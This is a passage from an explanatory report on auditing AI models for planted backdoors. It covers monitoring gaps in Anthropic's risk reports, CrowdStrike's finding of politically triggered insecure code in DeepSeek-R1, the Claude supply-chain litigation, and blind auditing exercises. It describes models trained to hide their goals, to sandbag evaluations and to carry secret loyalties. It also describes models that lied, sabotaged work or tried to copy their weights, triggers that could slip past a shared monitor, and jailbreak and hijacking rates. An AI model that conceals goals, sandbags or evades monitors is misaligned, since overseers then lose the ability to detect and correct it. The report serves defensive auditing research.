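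METR commented that a prompt that sets off misbehaviour in a model might also work on the AI monitor that is supposed to report it. This applies directly to planted triggers. Anthropic's monitor is an earlier Claude model, and if the same poisoned data was used to train both models, the monitor might overlook the misbehaviour that the trigger sets off.

In its earlier review, of the February text, METR also questioned Anthropic's claim that very subtle poisoning spread across large quantities of data "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on clean data. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning and that the claim was not obviously true, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. The experiments by Souly and colleagues give each side some support, since clean data counteracted the poison much more when it came afterwards than when the two were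 mixed.

METR recommended raising the monitor's coverage from 10% to nearly 100%, deliberately attacking the review processes to see what they miss, and using several different AI models for important reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, an arrangement METR wants to move away from. METR says the only redaction was that one minor point was reworded. METR considered only the question Anthropic had posed, so its agreement does not mean it found Opus 4.6 to be free of backdoors.

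### Monitoring the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model then available only to a small set of customers. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered the model its best-aligned so far, but also better at getting around restrictions, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. None of the report's core findings concerned suspected tampering. In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

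The April argument has a simpler structure. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic estimates the chance of an attempt from its evidence on alignment, and the chance of success from evidence on monitoring and security. Deliberate poisoning can raise both chances by giving the model a reason to act and instructions for avoiding the safeguards.

Anthropic repeats that it cannot definitively rule out poisoning. It also now lists backdoors among the ways a model could become misaligned. It classes them as "direct misalignment", in which the training data teaches a specific bad behaviour and the model repeats it in use. Anthropic expects direct misalignment to leave detectable signs in the data or in the design of the training exercises.

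That expectation is reasonable for an accident, such as a coding exercise that rewards cheating. But someone planting a backdoor has reason to remove the signs, and Phantom Transfer suggests that this is possible. Anthropic recognises that data can teach bad behaviour even when each item looks harmless, and it cites research on such backdoors. It considers the danger less severe because it does not expect the resulting behaviour to be strategic or covert, and because the behaviour would rarely coincide with a good opportunity to cause harm. The second reason is no stronger against a deliberate attacker than it was in February.

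The update also leaves out the pathways that involve outside use, because Mythos Preview was not generally available. One of these was the government pathway, which contained the February report's only direct discussion of backdoors planted by adversaries.

Before training, Anthropic examines the exercises used in reinforcement learning for flaws that would reward cheating. This review found numerous problems but missed others, and Anthropic has not measured how effective it is. During training, Anthropic monitors the model's attempts at the exercises. It uses the same tools to filter the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The monitoring found no sign of unexpected coherent goals, and no clear deception except in attempts to complete the task. But it would not detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the exercises.

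Anthropic also red-teamed its reinforcement learning monitoring system by trying to get bad behaviour past it. On 10 April, three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of this test to say that it had covered one key component of the system, not the full system. Anthropic also clarified which datasets it had used.

The difference matters when estimating the chance of detection. Suppose a component catches 90% of the bad episodes that reach it, but half of the bad episodes never do. The whole system then catches at most 45% of them, and fewer if a later filter discards some of the alerts.

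### What an audit result is worth

How much an audit should change an estimate depends on how often the audit is right. In a hypothetical case, 1% of models like the one under test are compromised, and the audit detects 60% of compromised models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones.

Out of 10,000 such models, 100 are compromised. The audit flags 60 of them and passes 40. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes 9,405. So 40 of the 9,445 models that pass are compromised, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is compromised from 1% to about 0.4%. Among the 555 flagged models, 60 are compromised, so a flag raises the probability to about 11%. Most flagged models are clean, but a flag is still a good reason to investigate. If a second, independent audit also flagged the model, the probability would be about 59%.

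The next table keeps the 1% starting point and the 5% false-alarm rate and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the audit flags compromised models no more often than clean ones, so its result is worthless.

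An average detection rate can also hide this problem. Suppose that 60 of the 100 compromised models misbehave in many situations, and the audit flags 58 of them. The other 40 have narrow triggers that the audit never activates, and it flags two of them by accident. The overall detection rate is still 60%, and a clean result lowers the total probability of compromise to about 0.4%. But the probability of a narrow trigger is about 0.4% both before the audit (40 models in 10,000) and after it (38 in 9,445). The audit therefore provides reassurance about broad misbehaviour but not about narrow triggers, and repeating it with the same methods would not change that.

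Nobody knows the real detection rate for hidden triggers. To measure it, auditors would need a representative sample of models that attackers had altered, including models whose tampering nobody has noticed. Researchers instead have to test detection on models they altered themselves, so their results depend on how well they hid the triggers.

Anthropic's exercises illustrate the difficulty. An automated auditor found the problem in seven of ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. It worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find only in its blind audit. All the exercises used models weaker than Opus 4.6.

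False-alarm rates are also uncertain. In another exercise, reviewers found highly concerning behaviour in four deliberately misaligned models, but also in all four comparison models. Anthropic attributes the behaviour in the comparison models to how it trained them.

One of Anthropic's evaluations measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never appeared in testing but appeared at least once in a larger deployment. Anthropic concluded that it had not drawn out Opus 4.6's full ability at the task, and it had no confidence in the result. An auditor in this position can still report the detection rate for each type of planted flaw and name the types it has never tried.

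## How a buyer judges a model it did not train: DeepSeek-R1 and military procurement

A buyer doesn't have the training logs and data reviews that Anthropic draws on in its risk reports, so it has to judge a model by its answers, sometimes its weights, and what it knows about the supplier. CrowdStrike, a US security company, judged DeepSeek-R1 by its answers, while the US Department of War based its judgement of Anthropic's Claude largely on the supplier. The dispute over Claude went to two courts.

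### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, writes less secure code when its system prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and varied one sentence of the system prompt, which specified what the code was for, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system based in Tibet. With 121 versions of the sentence and five attempts at each task, every model answered 30,250 prompts. The researchers ran the raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. Another AI model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure)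 to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as a check and found that the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With nothing added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. For the Tibetan control system, the rate was 27.2%. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or almost 50% in relative terms, as CrowdStrike reports it. In one example, R1 wrote payment code for a Tibetan financial institution with secret values typed directly into it. The code was not valid PHP, but R1 wrote that it followed PayPal's best practices. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the work in its visible reasoning.

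CrowdStrike compared R1 with two unnamed open models from Western companies, a 70-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model. The Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. But CrowdStrike doesn't give their vulnerability rates with the political wording added, so it's unclear how much of the effect on code quality is specific to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers and found the same bias as in R1, often stronger.

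CrowdStrike sells security software, so alarm about AI-written code is good for its business, and its write-up ends with an offer of a free trial. But it published the full list of modifiers, and anyone with enough computing power can run the same weights to try to reproduce its results.

### Planted behaviour, censorship or chance

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 without the modifier. In a single comparison, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tested 120 modified versions, so chance alone would produce an increase that large in about two of them. The company says several modifiers had statistically significant effects, but it does not report p-values or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

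The evidence for the overall pattern may well be stronger than the evidence for the headline figure. The list of modifiers implies that CrowdStrike combined Tibet with about a dozen settings, which would make some 3,000 answers. With that many answers, even a rise of three or four percentage points would be unlikely to occur by chance. The similar bias in the smaller model also makes chance a less likely explanation, unless the AI judge caused both results. The judge might mark code more harshly when it contains the word "Tibet", and CrowdStrike does not mention hiding such words from it.

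A buyer could deal with both doubts by choosing the Tibet prompt in advance, writing new tasks and removing the political words before marking the answers. With 2,500 answers for each version of the prompt, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than two or three percentage points.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the insecure code is a side effect of censorship training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, and that association could have affected its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, like the general hostility that appeared in models fine-tuned on insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to establish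 the cause. VentureBeat was less cautious and wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance".

The flaws look more like a side effect than a deliberate backdoor. An attacker would want code that runs and contains a hole they know how to exploit, so invalid PHP would not help them. The effect is also weak, since R1's flaw rate rose by eight percentage points, while AISLE's deliberately altered models put a malicious addition in every kernel change. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because an attacker who cared most about deniability might accept a weak effect.

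Further tests could separate the two explanations. If someone planted the behaviour, the same few exploitable flaws should recur, and R1's other work for Tibetan clients should be unaffected. If censorship training caused it, R1's translations and spreadsheets for those clients should probably also get worse, with the most damage on the subjects R1 censors most. Researchers could also train a clean model on censorship examples that contain no code and see whether its code for Uyghur clients deteriorates. Deterioration would show that such a side effect is possible, but not that it happened in R1. DeepSeek could investigate much more directly by searching its fine-tuning data for insecure code paired with these subjects and testing checkpoints from before and after the censorship training.

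A firm with Tibetan customers should review R1's code for them more closely, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for the firm's other work, because a supplier that planted one trigger may have planted others. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. For a buyer, this means naming its real customers, locations and products in the test prompts.

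### What CAISI tested

Seven weeks earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, had published its own study of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises how three DeepSeek models, including R1, and four US models performed on 19 benchmarks.

Most of CAISI's benchmarks measured performance, but its security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8%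 for the US models. CAISI also tested for political bias and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models. According to iHLS, a security news site, that test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the bias appeared in both English and Chinese.

These tests are useful, but they don't check for backdoors. A model could ignore every malicious instruction in the emails and websites it reads and still have a hidden trigger in its weights. NIST's summary lists no search for hidden triggers. It also lists no test of whether the model writes worse code for particular customers, which CrowdStrike later examined.

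The results are a good reason to limit what a DeepSeek agent can read and do, but they are not evidence that anyone tampered with the models. A model can be easy to hijack simply because its developer put little effort into preventing it. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model, and found it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. A good score is not evidence that a model is free of tampering, so a buyer worried about backdoors should be no more confident in GLM-5.2 because of this finding.

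CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary says that "American AI dominates". Readers should allow for this as they would for CrowdStrike's sales pitch.

### Could Anthropic alter Claude after delivery?

The Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, began using Claude Gov in March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He issued formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The Department's units had 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

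*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes both sides' evidence. The Department relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that AI models are acutely vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

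Michael thought the risk had grown during the negotiations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The Department concluded that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

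Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied that the company's role ends when it provides the model. After that, Anthropic can't access, change or shut down Claude Gov, or see the Department's prompts. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't drift. To update it, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

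The court found that the Department had not rebutted Ramasamy's account. The Department backed away from its claim about access after deployment and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the supplier.

That seems to settle the matter for the copy the Department already has, but it will need newer models, which Anthropic would train. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington made this point at a hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic's lawyer to forget the worry about a real-time "kill switch", because the model would still be unpredictable and AI would be totally different in three months.

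Experiments on backdoors give the Department a better argument than Michael's memo did. The California court observed that the Department had not explained why its own testing would fail to find hidden biases. *Sleeper Agents* and the later experiments suggest that testers will probably miss a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. But that applies to models from every supplier, including those that accept the Department's terms, and it is not evidence that Anthropic would plant anything.

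### Two rulings on two statutes

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. She also doubted that the Department feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

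The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2-1 on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant.

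The majority also gave practical reasons, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from carrying out some government users' requests. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Department reasonably feared that a critical defence system relying on Claude might fail to act when needed. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

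The courts were largely considering different moments, so they disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Lin accepted that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy on a model it has already delivered, while the D.C. Circuit was concerned with what Anthropic can do in training. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a critical analysis of the ruling, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates, although the government had abandoned its claim about altering Claude Gov after deployment.

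A declared restriction and a hidden backdoor can both make a military system fail, so the Department has good reason to care about both, but they need different treatment. A buyer can ask about a declared restriction, test for it and negotiate over it, which it can't do with a trigger it doesn't know about. For example, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

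On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

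### Treating the model as an insider

A buyer can also plan for the possibility that it has misjudged the supplier. In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network published a memorandum titled *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that government agencies and contractors treat the models they use as potential insider threats, much as they treat staff with security clearances.

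US policy defines an insider as someone with authorised access whose actions harm national security, whether or not they intend harm. In a memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both conditions. The Department of War runs models on classified networks, and in experiments models have lied, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. They acknowledge that models may not behave this way in real use. The memorandum covers models that develop the wrong goals and does not discuss tampering, but the same precautions can cover a compromised model because the definition ignores intent.

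Limiting access carries over best because it works even if nobody finds the trigger. A coding assistant that can't reach the login system can't weaken it, whatever is in its weights. Continued review carries over too. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to monitor models constantly, block harmful actions and decide in advance which behaviour will lead to a model losing its access. They describe reliability as a "continuously validated operational condition", which a buyer can't establish once and for all at purchase.

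Vetting is harder to transfer from people to models. Investigators vetting a person can look at years of employment, debts and foreign contacts. The nearest equivalent for a model is its provenance, which the buyer often can't see. Pistillo and colleagues instead recommend adversarial testing in the setting where the agency will use the model. This is good advice, and close to CrowdStrike's, but such tests can still miss behaviour that only a narrow trigger sets off.

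The risks from models and people differ more than Pistillo and colleagues suggest when they call them "functionally indistinguishable". People considering betrayal may show warning signs, and the threat of prison deters some of them, but neither safeguard applies to a backdoor. Thousands of copies of a model can also share the same backdoor, whereas a disloyal employee is only one person. Requiring two approvals for a sensitive action therefore provides little protection if both come from copies of one model. An employee's clearance covers the same person from year to year, but a supplier may replace its model every few months, so much of the vetting has to start again.

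Models are easier to supervise than people in other ways. An agency can log everything a model does, run the same test on it thousands of times and withdraw its access everywhere at once.

### What to put in the contract

A buyer that monitors a model sees only how it behaves in the buyer's own use. The buyer can also get some of the developer's evidence through a contract.

Suppliers should notify buyers before they change anything that can affect the model's behaviour, including the system prompt, safety filters and add-on weights. This applies even to small updates, such as the "patch" runs that Anthropic exempts from a new audit. A month's notice would give most buyers time to rerun their tests. Suppliers will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if they notify the buyer the same day and record what they changed.

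Version pinning means the supplier keeps providing one exact version until the buyer approves another. The arrangement Ramasamy describes for Claude Gov has much the same effect. A buyer with its own copy of the weights can check their hash, but a customer of a hosted service sees only a version name. The customer's contract should therefore require the host to log the hash of the weights in service and let an auditor check it. Pinning preserves any backdoor the model already has, and the pinned version will miss later improvements. The buyer therefore needs a commitment on how long the supplier will support each version, and the right to go back to the previous one.

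Provenance records should identify the base model, the sources of the training data and everyone who was able to change the weights. Few suppliers will hand over the training data, but they may agree to preserve it, along with earlier checkpoints, so that investigators can search the data and compare the weights with an original if something goes wrong. A buyer should also ask its software vendors which AI models their products contain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that procurement rules may already require some US government contractors to find and report any direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products, such as Claude, in government work.

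Auditors need access most when they are looking for hidden triggers. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing through black-box queries when they didn't know whom the model served, so the contract should give auditors the weights, training records and access logs. It should also let them report to the buyer without the supplier's approval, which would rule out a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's review.

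Whether the supplier accepts these terms will depend on the buyer's bargaining power. The Department of War had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and still could not get the usage terms it wanted. A small company will usually have to choose among standard contracts.

A company that downloads DeepSeek-R1 can't negotiate terms with DeepSeek, which has no contractual duty to explain how it trained the model. The company's version stays fixed, because DeepSeek can't change a file on someone else's server. If the company rents R1 from a cloud host instead, it can demand update notices and logs, but the host probably knows no more about R1's training than the company does.

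## Blind audits: can a team find a planted flaw?

The right to audit a model is useful to a buyer only if auditors can find hidden behaviour. Blind audits test whether they can. The organisers plant a flaw in the model themselves, so they can measure how often the auditors find it.

### Anthropic's 52 invented errors

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes the best-known blind audit. Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a goal it would not disclose, which was to give answers that reward models would score highly. A reward model is an AI model that scores another model's answers during training, in place of human raters. If it gives high scores to some bad answers, the model being trained can learn to produce them.

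The researchers invented 52 scoring errors of this kind. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They trained Claude on AI-written documents that presented the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, because at first it readily admitted this.

Before the audit, the researchers had to confirm that they had planted a general goal and not just 47 separate habits. They tested the model on the five errors they had held back and on new ones introduced during the test, and it exploited both kinds. Nothing linked these behaviours except what the model had learned about reward models, so the researchers were confident that it was aiming for high scores. Without this check, a failed audit would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no general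 goal to find.

Four auditing teams then investigated the model without being told how the researchers had trained it. Their access to the model varied. Three teams also received a representative sample of its training data, and one received none. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused the behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to give errors in reward models as the cause and identify all 52 behaviours.

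Three teams succeeded. They chatted with the model, listed its oddities, and asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the start of its answers as if it were writing private notes, and it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into "features" that people can try to interpret from the text that activates them. These clues led the teams to a very small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model for it.

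A researcher on the best-performing team found those documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that the sentence activated. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, so finding the documents may not have required extracting knowledge that the model was concealing. The features were more useful for explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. A search based on the recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors. Researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

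The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. It could see the model's odd behaviour but could not look up the documents that explained it. Anthropic considers access to the data crucial, but the teams also had different levels of access to the model, so the missing data may not fully explain the failure. A buyer using a hosted model is in a worse position than that team, because nobody tells the buyer which behaviour to explain.

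### What three out of four supports

Three of the four attempts succeeded, a rate of 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, so auditors could usually fail or almost always succeed. That interval also treats the four attempts as equivalent, although only three of the teams had the training data. All three of those teams succeeded, which gives an interval of 29% to 100%. The team without the data failed, but one failure is very little evidence of how often such teams would fail.

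All four teams also examined the same model. Testing more teams would have given a more precise success rate for that model, but wouldn't have shown how auditors would do on a different one. This model may have been unusually easy to diagnose, because a few documents explained all its flaws. Anthropic warns that auditors can't expect this in real cases and advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

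A later copy of the model was harder to audit in at least one respect. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but a simpler method for the later training. They tried two black-box techniques that had worked on the original. When the original model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of samples. When it was made to complete a third-person description of itself, it did so in 11.4%. Even the lower rate is useful, since 100 independent samples would give an auditor about a 70% chance of at least one revealing answer. On the copy, both rates were close to zero.

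### Five models at the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's teams knew that something was wrong with their model, so they could not raise a false alarm about a clean one. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise, published in December 2025, included clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that did this in a safety evaluation could hide a dangerous ability. The other three models were clean, though some had harmless quirks. A blue team of the same size had to decide which models were underperforming and on which tests, while a referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence.

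In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read test transcripts, question the models and measure their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It estimated a more than 90% chance that each clean model was underperforming. The only model it was willing to see deployed was one of the two underperformers.

The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time it classified two correctly, catching the underperformer it had previously recommended and narrowly clearing one of the clean models. But it became less suspicious of the other underperformer, which it had correctly flagged in the first phase.

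Declaring all five models clean without looking at them would have scored three out of five. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the final score is no evidence that the methods were better or worse than guessing. Separating the two kinds of error is more informative. In the first phase, the team found one of the two underperformers and raised false alarms on all three clean models. In the second, it again found one of the two and raised two false alarms. At error rates like these, an audit result should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

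Fine-tuning was much better at removing the problem than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both underperformers to full performance on that test, but it sometimes improved the clean models too. The blue team ran out of time to try this on every model. Taylor and colleagues think fine-tuning could have identified the second underperformer with more time, but they reached this view after learning the answers and don't treat it as strong evidence. Fine-tuning is less useful against most backdoors, because a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't supply the correct example.

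*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the exercise, describes black-box methods as largely ineffective and reports that the more promising methods need deeper access than developers often give outside evaluators.

### What a hint is worth

Lamerton and Roger's experiment with a secret loyalty to one politician, published in May 2026, also measured how much auditors gain from knowing what to look for. They defined five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level, they tested models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters using prepared prompts based on five techniques. They also held conversations at each level through Petri, an automated auditing tool.

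| Level | What the auditor knew | Prepared prompts | Automated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model | No clear difference from unaltered models |
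| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 18% for the 7-billion model | 40% to 50%, depending on the model |

Across all five techniques and the three model sizes, only about 5% of the prepared prompts at level 4 succeeded. No size was clearly easier to audit than the others.

The level 5 results are weaker than they look. The smallest model showed the loyalty in 40% of automated conversations, but an unaltered copy gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, because the prompts were extreme enough to get them from a clean model. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names. The prepared prompts drew loyal answers 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor who tested only the suspected name could not have known whether 18% was unusual.

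Detection was even harder in versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller share of poisoned data. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but it appeared only three times in 300 automated audit conversations, all at level 5.

Hints also helped, though not consistently, when auditors had a clean model for comparison. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (*Who's the Evil Twin?*, 2025) gave auditors pairs of similar models, one clean and one altered, over six rounds. Random guessing would pick the altered model half the time.

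In one round, the altered models classified ordinary images correctly but labelled any image with a small coloured mark as a truck. The most successful technique tested each model on slightly distorted images. It identified the altered model 82% of the time without a hint and 100% of the time after a hint that pointed to trucks. An earlier hint about the colours in the training images had made no difference. The truck hint did not improve a cruder test with random noise, which stayed close to chance. The distorted-image technique never recovered the mark itself, even when it identified the altered model every time.

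The later rounds used language models. In one, the red team trained a model to claim that incurable diseases could be cured, and gave the auditors the hint to ask for a story about a person with cancer. The auditors noticed that the altered model was more likely to write a happy ending, but did not work out what the red team had trained it to do. In another round, they needed a very strong hint to discover that a model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. They did best against a hidden system prompt, which they extracted in full without any hint.

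Outside an exercise, the closest thing auditors have to a hint is usually a user's complaint or an employee's tip. A company that keeps these reports, with the full prompts, gives its auditors a much better starting point than a general instruction to look for backdoors. A developer can also compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint. If the checkpoint predates the tampering, the two models are similar to one of Balappanawar and colleagues' pairs.

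### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't take the same test again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two major obstacles to auditing, which are the human time it requires and the difficulty of finding out whether an audit caught everything. AI agents help with both because they can repeat an audit as often as the organisers like.

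In *AuditBench*, the largest test so far, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into four models using different combinations of methods, and trained all 56 models not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

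With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on context, such as the Russian loyalty. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58%. In that tool, another AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

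The agent rarely noticed by itself that the model favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, a condition much like a trigger. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A backdoored model may similarly reveal its trigger if auditors make it write users' messages.

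The training method had a large effect on these results. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The models in the easiest group had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, while those in the hardest had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. No tool improved the agent's results on the hardest group by more than about two percentage points.

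Tools that examined the models' internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, which seems to contradict the UK exercise. This was partly because the agent used its evidence badly. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. An internal tool found features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable auditor might have connected those features to the cheating.

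The 58% is also a generous estimate of how well an automated audit would work in practice. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer who received ten suspicions about every model, clean or not, would have to investigate them all.

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on three saboteur models and two harmless ones, so it could measure false alarms as well as detections. A person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) limit their conclusion to models that sabotage openly. With so few models, the exact 95% intervals run from 29% to 100% for the detection rate and from 0% to 84% for the false-alarm rate.

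### Designing a useful exercise

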